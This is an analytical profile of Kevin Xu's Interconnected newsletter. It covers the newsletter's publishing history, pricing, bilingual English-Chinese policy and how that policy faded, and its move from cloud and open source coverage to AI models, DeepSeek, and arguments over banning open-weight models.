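# Kevin Xu's Interconnected newsletter: its format, readers and subjects since 2020

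## What Interconnected is and how it is published

Interconnected is a newsletter on technology, business, investing and geopolitics. Kevin Xu, who worked in the Obama White House and later as an executive at the software company GitHub, has written it since early 2020. He emails it to readers and posts it on its own website, with a parallel edition on Substack, a newsletter hosting service. For more than three years he wrote every post in both English and Chinese, but most now come out only in English. The early posts were largely about cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over the internet) and open source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Recent posts are mainly about AI models, the chips and data centres behind them, and the rivalry between the US and China. Most posts are free, and members who pay $100 a year get the rest. Xu also runs an investment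 fund, Interconnected Capital, which buys shares in listed technology companies, and he publishes its results in the newsletter.

Several terms recur in Xu's posts from the last few years. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. American labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, while Chinese labs regularly release theirs. Sovereign AI is a country's effort to have AI infrastructure or models under its own control. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in Xu's posts usually US limits on advanced AI chips for China.

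Interconnected is easy to confuse with Interconnects, a separate newsletter by Nathan Lambert that covers some of the same subjects. In the summer of 2026, both covered Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from China. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* discussed how open models affect the economics of the leading labs, while Xu wondered how they would affect one lab's stock market listing.

### One author, four positions

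Xu describes the newsletter's subject as a Venn diagram of builders (entrepreneurs and engineers), operators (business managers), investors, and regulators, a term he uses for politicians as well as officials. He thinks that spotting the connections among these groups helps people build and invest in companies, hire, and make sense of the news.

Interconnected's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026), a letter from July, follows one event from regulators to builders and investors. Earlier that summer, the White House had banned Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and the ban lasted 18 days. While Fable was unavailable, GLM, a rival model from the Chinese builder Z.ai, rose to prominence and pushed open source AI to the front of the discussion. Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards. Anthropic, meanwhile, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Xu expects the growing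 importance of open models to affect how investors treat the offering.

Operators get the least attention in this chain. Xu observes that Anthropic is winning more business from governments and enterprises, which leaves it less room for error. He also predicts that within three years the market will settle much as mobile phones did, with Anthropic and OpenAI keeping loyal, mostly locked-in customers, as Apple does, and open models serving a long tail of businesses, as Android does. His account of how one circle affects the next is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. He has no figures for how many companies changed supplier during the 18 days, and he admits that he does not yet know how Kimi K3 will affect the market.

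Xu bases his claim to authority on having worked in all four positions. A biography on AAJA Studio, a site of the Asian American Journalists Association, lists the corresponding jobs: founder of an e-commerce company and a health insurance startup, executive and adviser at technology companies, venture investor, and White House staffer. Xu gives a fuller account in *Re-Introduction*, which he wrote for Interconnected in 2023. After working on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, he spent a few years at the Commerce Department and the White House, mostly on press and communications. He then went to law school at Stanford, where he also took graduate computer science courses. Next he joined PingCAP, a company that makes an open source database, to build its teams outside China. He then invested in early-stage companies, partly with the venture firm OSS Capital, and in 2021 joined GitHub,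 the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and share code, to lead its expansion abroad. He left in late 2023 to start the fund. Contributor notes at The Wire China and ChinaFile give the same outline, though contributors normally supply such notes themselves.

Xu's career explains much of what he writes about. His work in Washington led to a post on JEDI, a huge Defense Department cloud contract that the big American providers fought over, and his work at PingCAP led to his many posts on databases, chips and open source. He says campaign work also made his writing combative, and running parts of a startup left him with no patience for commentators who have never had to make anything work. The regulator's claim is the weakest of the four, because Xu has not described writing or enforcing rules, though handling the press for an administration does teach a person how officials in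 Washington talk and what they fear.

### From two posts a week to a paid membership

Xu dates the start of Interconnected to February 2020, and the other evidence roughly agrees. In Interconnected's *Building a Bilingual Newsletter* (November 2020), he called it a ten-year project in its tenth month. In December 2024 he gave its age as four years and nine months, which would put the start in March 2020. The earliest posts in Interconnected's ranking of its most-read articles of 2020 are a survey of where the big cloud companies keep their data centres, from 5 March, and a comparison of how those companies coped with the pandemic's first surge in demand, from 8 March. A ranking by page views can easily omit earlier posts, so February remains the best date.

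Xu built the site on Ghost, an open source publishing system, because he wanted control over the design and because Ghost already had tools for collecting subscribers and charging them. At first, a link at the top of each post jumped down to the Chinese half, but there was no link back. Xu then noticed that OpenAI, which also used Ghost, had a button on its charter page that switched between English and Chinese, and he hired a contractor to copy the idea. The button, an archive section and some tidying of the layout cost him less than $200. Ghost's email template had no room for a switch, so he put a note at the top of each message telling Chinese readers where to go.

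In the first year, subscribers got a long analysis every Thursday and a digest of six news stories with comments every Sunday. From 25 October 2020, Xu opened the digest with a more personal letter. He largely kept to this schedule. Interconnected's listing shows 23 posts between that date and 17 January 2021, or about 1.9 a week, even though he dropped the Sunday digest for several weeks to finish a four-part series on globalisation. At some point in the next two years, he switched to a single weekly post. On the site's front page, Xu promised one new post every week and billed Interconnected as the "Internet's only bilingual newsletter" in its field.

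Xu started the Substack edition in 2023, judging by his note there that the standalone site holds three years of earlier bilingual writing. Both were running by the time of his re-introduction that year. He published the identical English text on Substack for what he called the network effect: Substack's readers find new newsletters through the ones they already follow, and a standalone site doesn't get that traffic. He kept using the website to display both languages well. Once he had mostly stopped writing in Chinese, the two editions became nearly interchangeable, with the same posts under the same headings.

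Xu had planned a paid layer since at least November 2020, along with a community, audio, video and simulation games. *blog Featured Site*, an October 2022 profile of the newsletter from the registry for .blog web addresses, listed the first paid version at $80 per month for premium posts, early access to investments alongside Xu and a one-to-one consulting call. "Month" is probably a slip for "year", because $80 a month would be $960 a year, nearly ten times the price Xu set later. When he set that price, he also promised existing subscribers that they could keep the old one forever as thanks for their early support, which would only be a benefit if the old price was lower. His announcement doesn't include the old price, so the yearly figure is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

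In a late 2023 post on Interconnected, Xu announced Interconnected 2.0, his name for joining the newsletter to an investment fund. He told readers that he had left GitHub and would run a fund for listed companies that supply the AI economy, which he called "picks and shovels". He would also offer Interconnected Premium at $100 a year. He offered no monthly plan because he wanted long relationships with subscribers, and he pointed to three years and ten months of steady writing, "all for free", as proof that he would stay. (The phrase seems to conflict with the earlier paid tier, though that tier may have had few posts of its own.) Substack requires a monthly price, so Xu set it at $999,999 and asked readers to ignore it, according to the plan details that Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters, reproduces.

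For their money, members get four things:

- quarterly reports on the fund's portfolio
- one to two posts a week on average, against one a week for free subscribers
- a private link for booking a video call with Xu, to talk over a stock, a policy question or a new project
- early access to whatever he does next, such as a book or an investment deal

Of the four, only the calls put a member in direct contact with Xu. His description includes no length or limit for them, so their value depends on how much time he has to give.

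The portfolio reports, which are first on the list, are mostly free. Xu puts a ($) in the title of members-only posts, and only two of the nine quarterly, half-year and annual letters about the fund between May 2024 and April 2026 have one, those for the first and third quarters of 2025. Members mainly pay for extra commentary, on subjects such as Alibaba's cloud business or why the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was hiring in Inner Mongolia.

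By December 2024 the back catalogue had become unwieldy, so Xu sorted it into a handful of categories. He announced the change in Interconnected as clearing "tech debt", programmers' slang for old work that still needs tidying up. Investors could start with the fund's letters, technologists with "Cloud War" and "Open Source", and everyone else with long profiles of entrepreneurs. Xu added a "Sovereign AI" category in October 2025. The older tags remain, and at the end of 2025 Interconnected had 62 posts under open source and 60 under AI.

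### How often it appears

Interconnected's promise of a weekly post can be checked against its archive page, which in mid-2026 listed exactly 100 posts, dated from 8 February 2024 to 26 June 2026. Earlier posts are still online but aren't listed there.

| Period | Posts | For members only | Posts per week | Free posts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February to 31 December 2024 | 38 | 14 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
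| 2025 | 44 | 19 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 January to 26 June 2026 | 18 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Whole list | 100 | 39 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Paying members have received about four posts every five weeks, somewhat fewer than the minimum promised. Free subscribers have received one every two weeks, half of what Xu offers them, and that rate has barely changed in two and a half years. In 2025 the $100 fee bought 19 members-only posts, at a little over $5 each. Including the letter of 22 July, Xu has published at least 19 posts in 2026, counting both free and paid.

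Interconnected published nothing between 17 April and 12 May 2026. Xu had told readers in *Q1 2026 Performance Update* (2026) that he would pause to visit AI labs and companies in four Chinese cities. There was a slightly longer gap, of 26 days, in March and April 2024. A count of posts also leaves out the online dashboard that Xu built early in 2026 and updates every two weeks, which tracks the moratoriums American localities have imposed on building new data centres.

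Still, Xu now publishes less than half as often as he did in the winter of 2020, when he had a day job as an investor and wrote everything twice.

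## Why it was written in English and Chinese, and why that faded

Three months after his first post, Xu took a break from analysis to explain why he was writing everything in two languages. The US and China trusted each other less and less, he wrote, and the distrust was already hurting innovation, business and relations between the two governments. He blamed a lack of what he called information accountability. His argument has four steps:

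1. Most people who get similar information will reach similar conclusions.
2. This breaks down when readers can't tell who answers for the information. Most of it comes from media companies, think tanks, universities and government agencies, which Xu calls faceless, and people don't trust institutions much.
3. Readers are more sceptical still of anything in the language of a country they have doubts about, however good the information is. Xu says its value gets "lost in suspicion", a play on "lost in translation".
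4. If one named person writes both the English and the Chinese, readers of either know whom to trust and whom to blame, and their suspicion can fade.

Information accountability means that readers can hold one named person responsible for what they read. Xu would be accountable for a post he signed even if it were full of mistakes or wildly one-sided, but if an anonymous translator put it into Chinese, readers would have nobody to hold responsible for the wording, even if the translation were perfect. Accountability may improve accuracy in the long run, since it gives a writer a reason to check his facts, but only if readers notice mistakes and complain.

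Xu also holds that readers should judge information only by whether it is true and useful. Strictly applied, this would make the author's identity as irrelevant as the language. But few readers can check where a company keeps its servers, so they rely on whoever is telling them. Xu wants that to be a person they can question.

Xu saw language as just a tool for delivering information, so he didn't think a bilingual newsletter had to be about the US and China. Many of his early posts covered the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, which had little presence in China, and he wrote those in Chinese too. The policy was consistent but took a lot of work, because he had to write a second version even of posts that had little to do with distrust between the two countries.

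### The defence of Zoom

Xu's one example of suspicion came from his own newsletter. In spring 2020, as millions of people started using the video-calling service Zoom because of the pandemic, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published an analysis of its security. It found that the encryption keys for some North American calls had passed through servers in Beijing, and that Zoom employed at least 700 people in China to develop its software. In his post *In Defense of Zoom*, Xu accepted both facts but objected to the presentation, especially the heading "A US Company with a Chinese Heart?". He thought it spread FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt), an old sales tactic in the technology industry.

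Xu pointed out that Zoom had regularly listed its Chinese engineers as a risk in its filings with the US stock market regulator, and that Amazon or the Australian company Telstra ran all of Zoom's data centres in China. Google, Microsoft and IBM also employed engineers there. But Zoom had falsely claimed to offer end-to-end encryption, which allows only the participants' devices to decode a call, and Xu called this perhaps its worst mistake. He then argued that full encryption might make calls work less well, and asked whether his hip-hop dance teacher, who was living on income from Zoom classes, really needed it.

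Xu says English readers reacted to the post with "knee-jerk skepticism" just because it had a Chinese version. Some of them contacted him, got to know him and dropped their suspicion. He says this worked only because he alone was responsible for everything in the newsletter.

The story makes it plausible that some readers distrust a text because of its language, and that contact with the author can help. It doesn't show how common either is, because Xu doesn't say how many readers complained or quote any of them, and the readers he won over were those who had contacted him. They also had another reason for doubt, since he was defending a company criticized for its links to China. Separating the two causes would require showing the same post to two groups of readers and hiding the Chinese half from one. Xu removed the suspicion by talking with readers, which an author writing only in English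 could also have done. If he is right about the cause, the Chinese version created that suspicion.

Some suspicion of Zoom was reasonable. In its *Response to Research From University of Toronto's Citizen Lab*, Zoom admitted that some meetings might have connected to systems in China by mistake. On 7 June, according to Human Rights Watch (2020), it closed the account of a Chinese dissident in the US who had held a memorial for the Tiananmen massacre. It later restored the account. Fortune's *Zoom's censorship stumble is a familiar narrative for tech* (2020) quoted the company's admission that its response should not have affected users outside mainland China. Closing an account is different from handing over data, so Xu's points about servers and engineers still stood. But he had also written that companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Zoom often resist government demands for user data and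 "don't just roll over", and Zoom had more or less given in on censorship. Readers who felt misled knew they could write to Xu, but knowing that in April would not have made his post a better guide to the company.

### Same facts, different conclusions

The security expert Bruce Schneier read the same Citizen Lab analysis as Xu but took a very different view of the China connection. Schneier (2020), in *Security and Privacy Implications of Zoom*, called it "worrisome" because Chinese programmers might add backdoors (hidden ways in) to the code at their government's request. He and Xu agreed on the basic facts, and both criticised Zoom's encryption. They disagreed about how seriously to take a risk that Citizen Lab had raised as a possibility, and a Chinese version of the analysis wouldn't have settled that.

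Conflicting interests are an even bigger problem for Xu's argument. In his 2023 re-introduction on Interconnected, he illustrated the harm of ignorance with a 2021 speech in Mandarin by Morris Chang, the founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Chang questioned building chip factories in Arizona, and Xu translated the speech. If the US government had known about it and listened, Xu wrote, taxpayers would probably not be supporting factories in a city that was running out of water. But an official who wants chips made in the US for security reasons could read the whole speech, agree that Arizona is a poor site, and fund the factories anyway. The official might also suspect Chang of wanting to keep production in Taiwan, whatever language he spoke.

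Xu's text contains a partial reply. He claimed only that most people generally agree when they have similar information, and most readers aren't negotiating on behalf of a government. Better information could also resolve disputes based on mistakes. That is a good enough reason to write a newsletter, but it doesn't show that a lack of information accountability is the "root cause" of distrust between two rival powers.

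Xu complained about faceless institutions, but he evidently trusted one for what it had published over the years. In the Zoom post, he praised Citizen Lab's track record and called its work on Chinese censorship rigorous. Many institutions also name the reporters or researchers behind their work and have editors to catch mistakes. A lone author's main advantage is that readers can get a direct answer from the person who made every decision.

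A single author can still be biased. When Xu is wrong, he is likely to be wrong in both languages, whereas two independent writers might catch each other's errors. Readers can at least trace a slant to one person whose career they know, but this is harder across languages because the two versions were never identical. Xu explained on Interconnected in November 2020 that he wrote the English first, until it was about 85% done. He then used machine translation, at first Baidu Translate and later DeepL, to get a Chinese draft that he considered half done, and reworked it. He called this "trans-creating". As the author of both versions, he saw no need to stay faithful to either, so he cut background that Chinese readers already had and replaced jokes that wouldn't translate with plainer wording.

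In the Zoom post the tone changed too. The Chinese version accuses Citizen Lab of deliberately sensationalising its findings, a charge of intent that is missing from the same passage in English, and it drops the question mark from the "Chinese Heart" heading. (In both versions Xu denies that the group meant to help Zoom's competitors.)

Four years later, in *Time to Let Ant IPO*, Xu urged China to let the payments company Ant Group sell shares to the public. Ant's record-breaking listing had been cancelled in 2020. The Chinese version of the post is gentler about China. Xu told English readers that the country might really miss its growth target of "around 5%". He told Chinese readers that reaching the target could be a struggle, and didn't give the figure. He described listing in Shanghai as a "minor failure" for an ambitious technology company in the English version, and as less than ideal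 in the Chinese.

Two posts are too few to establish a pattern, and Xu kept some harsh language in the Chinese versions, including "torture" for what regulators had done to Ant. Other changes were the kind he had described in 2020, such as explaining the liquor maker Moutai to English readers and the "Mag 7" group of American technology stocks to Chinese ones. But someone who reads only one of the languages can't tell that the tone differs in the other.

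### From every post to the occasional one

During the roughly three years of fully bilingual posts, Xu sometimes added Japanese. The Japanese part of his About page says that he wants to build common ground and information accountability, and that readers are getting his own words without a media filter. By October 2022, the .blog site also described the newsletter as written in English, Chinese and sometimes Japanese. Xu has described himself as able to write in English and Chinese, without mentioning Japanese, so he presumably had help from a translator or a machine, and Japanese readers were probably reading a translation of his words.

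By 2023 he was describing his purpose as "bilingual information symmetry", or giving readers of English and Chinese the same information. One of his examples was Prosus, a Dutch holding company that made a fortune from its stake in the Chinese internet company Tencent. He wrote that few people outside China knew the story because the details were in Chinese sources. This goal differs from the one he set in 2020 because it requires only conveying the information, which software can increasingly do without him.

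In December 2024, Xu told readers of Interconnected that his bilingual writing had "tapered off". He attributed this to the workload, "probably some laziness", and the quality of AI translation. He said he would still write in both languages from time to time.

The workload explanation is easy to believe. By then Xu was also running his fund, and in 2020 he had already found writing in two languages "extra draining" and hired an intern, more fluent in both than he was, to edit everything. Better AI translation is a less complete explanation, because it should also have made his own Chinese versions quicker to produce. Those had always started as machine drafts. It probably mattered more because Chinese readers could now translate his English posts themselves.

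In 2020 Xu lamented that his English translation of a speech by Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, came 16 days after the speech. English readers can now get a usable translation almost at once, but nobody need take responsibility for it. Liu (2025), in *Ant Group Has Passed Hong Kong IPO Waiting Period*, reported in Chinese on Ant's new push towards the stock market, and the business news outlet Caixin published the report with an AI translation into English. Caixin warned readers that the translation might contain inaccuracies and gave them a button to show or hide the original. The English version carries the reporter's name, but readers have no assurance that the reporter stands behind the translation.

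Xu was accountable for his Chinese posts, even though a machine drafted them, because he reworked the drafts and published them under his own name. He could do the same with an AI translation today. He already takes this approach to other work, and on Interconnected's home page he describes the "team" that tracks local bans on new data centres as himself and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accountability doesn't strictly require a single author either. Xu shared the byline of *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* with Nathan Lambert of Interconnects in June 2026, and readers still knew who was responsible for it.

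Readers who translate a post themselves miss the changes Xu used to make for a Chinese audience. Xu has also lost a way to improve the English version. In 2020 he found that writing the Chinese version exposed passages in the English that were vague, inaccurate or badly explained.

The Ant post of October 2024 has a full Chinese text, and that December Xu named it as his most recent bilingual piece. His re-introduction that month was in English only, although he had written the 2023 one in both languages. In 2020 he wrote a three-part series on open source in China in both languages, but *Chinese Open Source*, his long history of the country's open source programmers from March 2026, is in English apart from the odd Chinese term. Interconnected's archive lists even the Ant post only by its English title, so the titles don't show which other posts are bilingual.

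Xu returns to the idea behind "lost in suspicion" in the 2026 history, this time applying it to software. He complains that people in the West dismiss whatever China builds as stolen or the result of cheating, and he argues that open source lets them judge the technology on merit alone.

Descriptions of the newsletter are out of date. In August 2026, Xu's About page still called it a "weekly, bilingual (English/Chinese)" publication. *Why subscribe?*, on Substack, used the same words in April and sent readers to the website for the bilingual version. Lawfare's contributor page, *Kevin Xu*, also called the newsletter bilingual in a copy saved in June. The About page's language versions no longer match. The Chinese version offers paying members slightly more posts than the English one, plus monthly market notes, and the Japanese version still lists Xu as working at GitHub.

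## From cloud computing and open source to AI models and chips

Interconnected has turned to AI since its early years. AI models are missing from Xu's most-read posts of 2020 and 2021, but they now account for about half of his titles. He has written about chips since the newsletter's first summer, though less often lately.

### Cloud, code and chips, 2020 to 2023

There is no complete list of titles for the first four years, but Xu's year-end rankings, tags and lists of favourites give a partial picture.

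Of Interconnected's ten most-read posts of 2020, six were about cloud computing, one was about chip design and none was about AI. Xu warned that ranking by page views favours posts from early in the year. Some of the cloud posts were very practical. Xu surveyed data centres in March because he thought their coverage was a good guide to a cloud's basic quality. He found list prices less useful because big customers negotiate.

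That May he began his series on open source in China. The first part, *Open Source in China*, introduced the companies, investors and programmers involved. The online retailer JD.com ran one of the largest installations of Kubernetes, software from Google that manages programs across many servers. Tencent had started publishing code after a fight with a security company in 2010 hurt its reputation. Xu also reported that some Chinese giants were known for releasing failed internal projects to the public and calling them contributions.

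Xu turned to chips in July with a post on RISC-V, an open source standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Anyone may design a chip around it, which appeals to a country that fears sanctions. In Interconnected's *September 6, 2020* (2020), a news digest, Xu put China's planned spending on its chip industry at $1.4 trillion over five years and asked whether people would deliver what the money was meant to buy. One bad example was HSMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan that had attracted about $18 billion in investment and subsidies. Nobody had worked on its factory for eight months, and its staff were sitting in a makeshift office nearby. A later post called HSMC China's "Semiconductor Theranos", after the fraudulent American blood-testing startup. That post was one of four on chips among the 15 most-read of 2021, according to Interconnected (2021), and again none of the 15 was about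 AI. The three most common tags that year were open source, the cloud industry and developers.

Xu's coverage of TikTok combined politics and cloud computing. In the same September digest, he doubted that an American buyer could run the app without its Chinese recommendation algorithm. If the algorithm stayed in China, American users' data would have to go there to train it, which the sale was meant to prevent. In May 2021, Xu passed on rumours that TikTok was the big customer Alibaba's cloud business had just lost. After BuzzFeed reported on leaked recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, he wrote two posts on the app's credibility problem in America and filed the second under Oracle, the American cloud company. He was still writing about the subject in June 2025, when he asked members whether Oracle ran the largest "Chinese cloud" in America.

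Xu wrote about some subjects only for a time. In January 2021 he named five themes for the year, including innovative cities outside the US, stock exchanges and digital currency, but not AI. The currency theme grew into a five-month series on the e-CNY, the digital yuan issued by China's central bank, which covered its technology, its use as a product and the institutions behind it. In 2022 Xu wrote about American technology companies giving up on China, among them LinkedIn, Yahoo and Airbnb. Neither subject has appeared in a title since early 2024.

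Xu didn't foresee the rise of Chinese open source AI models. In December 2021 China's industry ministry set a target of two or three open source communities with "global influence" by 2025, and Interconnected listed six candidates: a self-driving system from Baidu, an operating system from Huawei, a chip design from Alibaba, two databases and a tool for routing web traffic. The list included no language models, which were the Chinese open source projects that got the world's attention in 2025.

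The turn came in 2023. The Open Source page of Xu's Substack edition lists 12 posts from May 2023 to August 2025, and going by their titles, 11 are about AI. The label stayed the same while its main subject changed from databases and programmers' tools to models. Xu's six favourite posts of the year, which he collected in Interconnected (2023), show the overlap. Half of them concern chips:

- the trial of a former South Korean chip executive accused of corporate espionage after working in China
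- the costs of splitting supply chains between countries, worked out from TSMC's earnings calls
- the side effects of the tighter American controls on AI chips in October 2023

Another favourite was about Meta's decision to release its Llama models openly. Xu said it corrected his earlier "one-dimensional" view of the company's motives. He had come to see the release as a defensive tactic, since a rival can't charge much for something Meta gives away.

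### What the titles show since 2024

Sorted by main subject, the 100 titles on Interconnected's archive page come out like this:

| Main subject | 2024 (from 8 February) | 2025 | 2026 (to 26 June) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models and labs | 9 | 17 | 9 | 35 |
| Chips, cloud and data centres | 6 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Investing | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| US-China and technology policy | 5 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
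| Other | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| All titles | 38 | 44 | 18 | 100 |

The AI row includes national AI projects, the use of AI at work and the AI contest between countries. Export controls, antitrust cases and proposed bans are under policy, and the fund's letters are under investing. Many titles could go in more than one row. For example, "Stargate is America's Sovereign AI" is counted under AI but concerns a data-centre project. There are only 18 titles in 2026, so moving two of them to another row changes that row's share by 11 percentage points.

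Even so, AI's share of titles rose from 24% in 2024 to 39% in 2025 and 50% in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek appears in seven titles since January 2025 and in none before. Posts about AI mostly replaced miscellaneous ones. In 2024 Xu was still profiling the founders of the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL, and asking whether Chinese provinces were deliberately understating their growth figures.

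The newsletter's coverage of chips didn't grow along with its coverage of AI. Three titles in 2024 and three in 2025 are mainly about chips or chipmakers, and a few others are about export controls and antitrust cases. No title in the first half of 2026 is mainly about chips or chipmakers. The infrastructure posts have moved towards companies that rent out AI computing power, especially Nebius, which appears in six titles. Xu's fund owns shares in Nebius.

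Sovereign AI is the only heading in the site menu with AI in its name, and there is no heading for chips. Xu had introduced sovereign AI to members in March 2024 by asking whether anyone needed it.

Xu's favourites of 2025 also fit the pattern, and none is mainly about chips. He chose a letter from the fund and posts on AI in the United Arab Emirates, China's open models, two AI cloud companies, and the engineers who install AI inside big companies.

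Much of this coverage continues Xu's earlier interest in cloud infrastructure, which AI now uses. In early March 2020 he asked whether the industry was right to ignore Alibaba's cloud business, and in February 2025 he titled a post "Alibaba Cloud: No Longer Ignored". In 2020 he also mapped data centres as a sign of quality. Interconnected returned to them as a political problem in an April 2026 post on the local campaigns to stop them.

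### Changing his mind about DeepSeek

On 3 January 2025, a few weeks before DeepSeek became famous, Xu tried to explain to his members how a Chinese lab had trained such a good model so cheaply. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model at roughly $6 million, and Xu estimated that Meta's comparable Llama model would have cost 11 times as much. The $6 million leaves out most of DeepSeek's spending. Nathan Lambert estimated that running the company for a year cost closer to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion. In *DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages*, Xu credited features that few labs anywhere shared, and he warned readers against reading too much into one success.

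ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, published a long excerpt in *DeepSeek's Edge*. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, so it had no business model and its researchers never had to compete with paying customers for chips. It also ran its own data centre, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic relied on Microsoft and Amazon. These two advantages gave it a third, engineers who had become very good at getting more out of limited hardware. For example, they stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32 to save memory, and wrote their own code to keep data moving between chips. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, Xu again told people to pause before seeing a larger pattern.

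Less than six months later, he argued for a larger pattern himself in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* (June 2025). By then, the three highest-scoring open models on one widely used index all came from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba and the startup MiniMax. He took part of his explanation from Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks. His argument rests on three claims.

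1. **Expertise.** China educates a large share of the world's AI researchers, and its factories and biotech companies employ specialists in many other fields. Those specialists matter because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, needs someone who knows what a good answer is.
2. **Data.** Chinese industry produces plenty of high-quality data from real work. Chinese labs can also use both the Chinese internet and the global one, while the leading American labs have mostly stayed out of China.
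3. **Open source as the default.** Academics normally share their work, and Chinese labs are close to universities. Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied, makes researchers spend time inside companies it has invested in if they want promotion.

Xu concluded that labs that publish their models and tools can build on each other's work, while closed American labs solve the same problems separately. He suspected that a good part of the $365 billion that six big American companies were expected to spend on data centres in 2025 would go on duplicated work.

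The argument depends mostly on the third claim, for which Xu also gave a different explanation. Giving technology away is a well-known tactic for companies that are behind, he wrote, and Chinese labs admitted they were behind. If the labs are open because of their culture, they'll stay open after they catch up, but they have less reason to if openness is a tactic. The evidence up to June 2025 fits both explanations, because none of these labs had yet taken a clear lead. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, which shows that a Chinese lab doesn't have to be open.

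In December, Xu admitted in Interconnected (2025) that "even I thought DeepSeek was a one and done phenomenon". He said the steady run of models from Alibaba, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai had changed his mind. The change was smaller than it sounds, because he already knew about the culture of Chinese engineers and lacked only results from a second and third lab. In the ChinaTalk interview, while warning against generalising, he had described a generation of Chinese engineers who fixed bugs in the middle of the night for the pride of seeing Western companies use their software.

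Xu also kept his original view of DeepSeek. In January 2026, he wrote in Interconnected's *No Business Model* that its models were no longer the most capable, cheapest or most open among open models, but that its lack of outside investors still set it apart. Two months later, in his history of Chinese open source, he wrote that DeepSeek may be an anomaly, while the other labs grew out of a software scene that took two decades to mature.

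The data claim has held up worst. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of adversarial distillation, or training their own models on a rival's outputs without permission. Xu visited most of China's leading labs that spring, including the three accused. He then called it a "myth" that China had a data advantage in developing frontier models, though a year earlier he had written that Chinese labs had "quite the data advantage". In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), he explained that independent labs distilled because they were desperate for good data, while labs inside big technology companies could use data from the rest of the business.

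Others still make the argument he dropped. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, treats data as one of China's strengths and notes that Beijing has formally made it a factor of production, like land or labour. Both views could be right if factory data helps companies use AI but is little help in training a frontier model. But in his 2025 post, Xu had called industrial data the best kind for training.

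### The case against a ban

Xu was defending open source against Washington well before AI policy became major news. In an October 2023 post titled "Washington is Using China to Destroy Open Source", he called the effort undemocratic. In June 2026 he and Lambert wrote an op-ed, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, to reach a general audience beyond the readers of newsletters like his. They published it themselves after many media outlets turned it down. The White House had just barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Xu and Lambert feared that open models would be next.

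Xu and Lambert base their case on the history of software. Open source came out of universities that didn't want to depend on big companies, and students everywhere now learn to program with it. It lets people try out ideas for free, as Mark Zuckerberg did with the first version of Facebook. It also helps small companies challenge big ones. Linux broke Windows' dominance, and open models now challenge what they call the "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. On China, they argue that many American startups rely on Chinese models because they can't afford the closed ones, so a ban would hurt those startups and push other countries towards Chinese technology. They want America to support more open models of its own instead.

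Their answer on security is less convincing. They say open models are mostly safer because more engineers can find and fix faults. That is a good argument for source code, which a programmer can read, but reading a model's weights reveals little about what it will do. Many labs also publish little besides the weights. Xu had noted in January that DeepSeek never released its training data or its main training code. Their argument about privacy is stronger, since a company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone.

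Xu and Lambert concede only that open models which reach "frontier capabilities" are worth monitoring, but monitoring can't undo a release. The White House could cut people off from Anthropic's model within a day because Anthropic runs it. Nobody can do that to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If such a model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems, its maker can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch. Xu and Lambert praise users' freedom to remove unwanted behaviour such as censorship, but it also lets them remove a model's refusal to help with an attack.

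This is a strong reason for care before releasing a very capable model, but a weaker reason for an American ban, which couldn't recall Chinese weights either and would mostly stop law-abiding companies from using them. Hsu takes a middle position in *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, arguing that the US should support open models "where safety allows" without opening every frontier model at once. Xu and Lambert could probably accept that, but they don't say how capable a model must be before they would want its maker to hold it back.

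The question became urgent within a month, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* called the model almost as good as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported worries in Washington about how a Chinese lead would affect cyber capabilities.

### Apple, Android and 2029

Xu had been telling readers since February 2025 that the AI contest was about open versus closed models and "not (just)" about the US versus China. In August 2026, Fortune posed almost the same idea as a question in the headline *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open vs. closed* (2026).

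Xu expects that contest to end in a split like the one in smartphones, with Anthropic and OpenAI in Apple's position and open models in Android's. He made this prediction in his July letter for Interconnected Capital (2026) and dates the split to July 2029. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI will make the most money, though Google and ByteDance may join them. He expects many of the open models to be Chinese, some to be American, and some to be built by countries that want their own.

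Xu had used the comparison before, suggesting in 2021 that if Tesla's software was the iOS of self-driving, Baidu's open system might become its Android. He admits that the analogy is imperfect because the AI market is much bigger and has room for more winners, but it has a more serious problem. Android is a single system that Google develops and phone makers use to sell phones, whereas open models come from many separate labs that give away the expensive part, the model itself. Xu writes that these labs "will do fine" but doesn't explain who will pay for the next round of training. DeepSeek has its founder's hedge fund and Alibaba has a cloud business, but an independent lab such as Moonshot needs another source of money.

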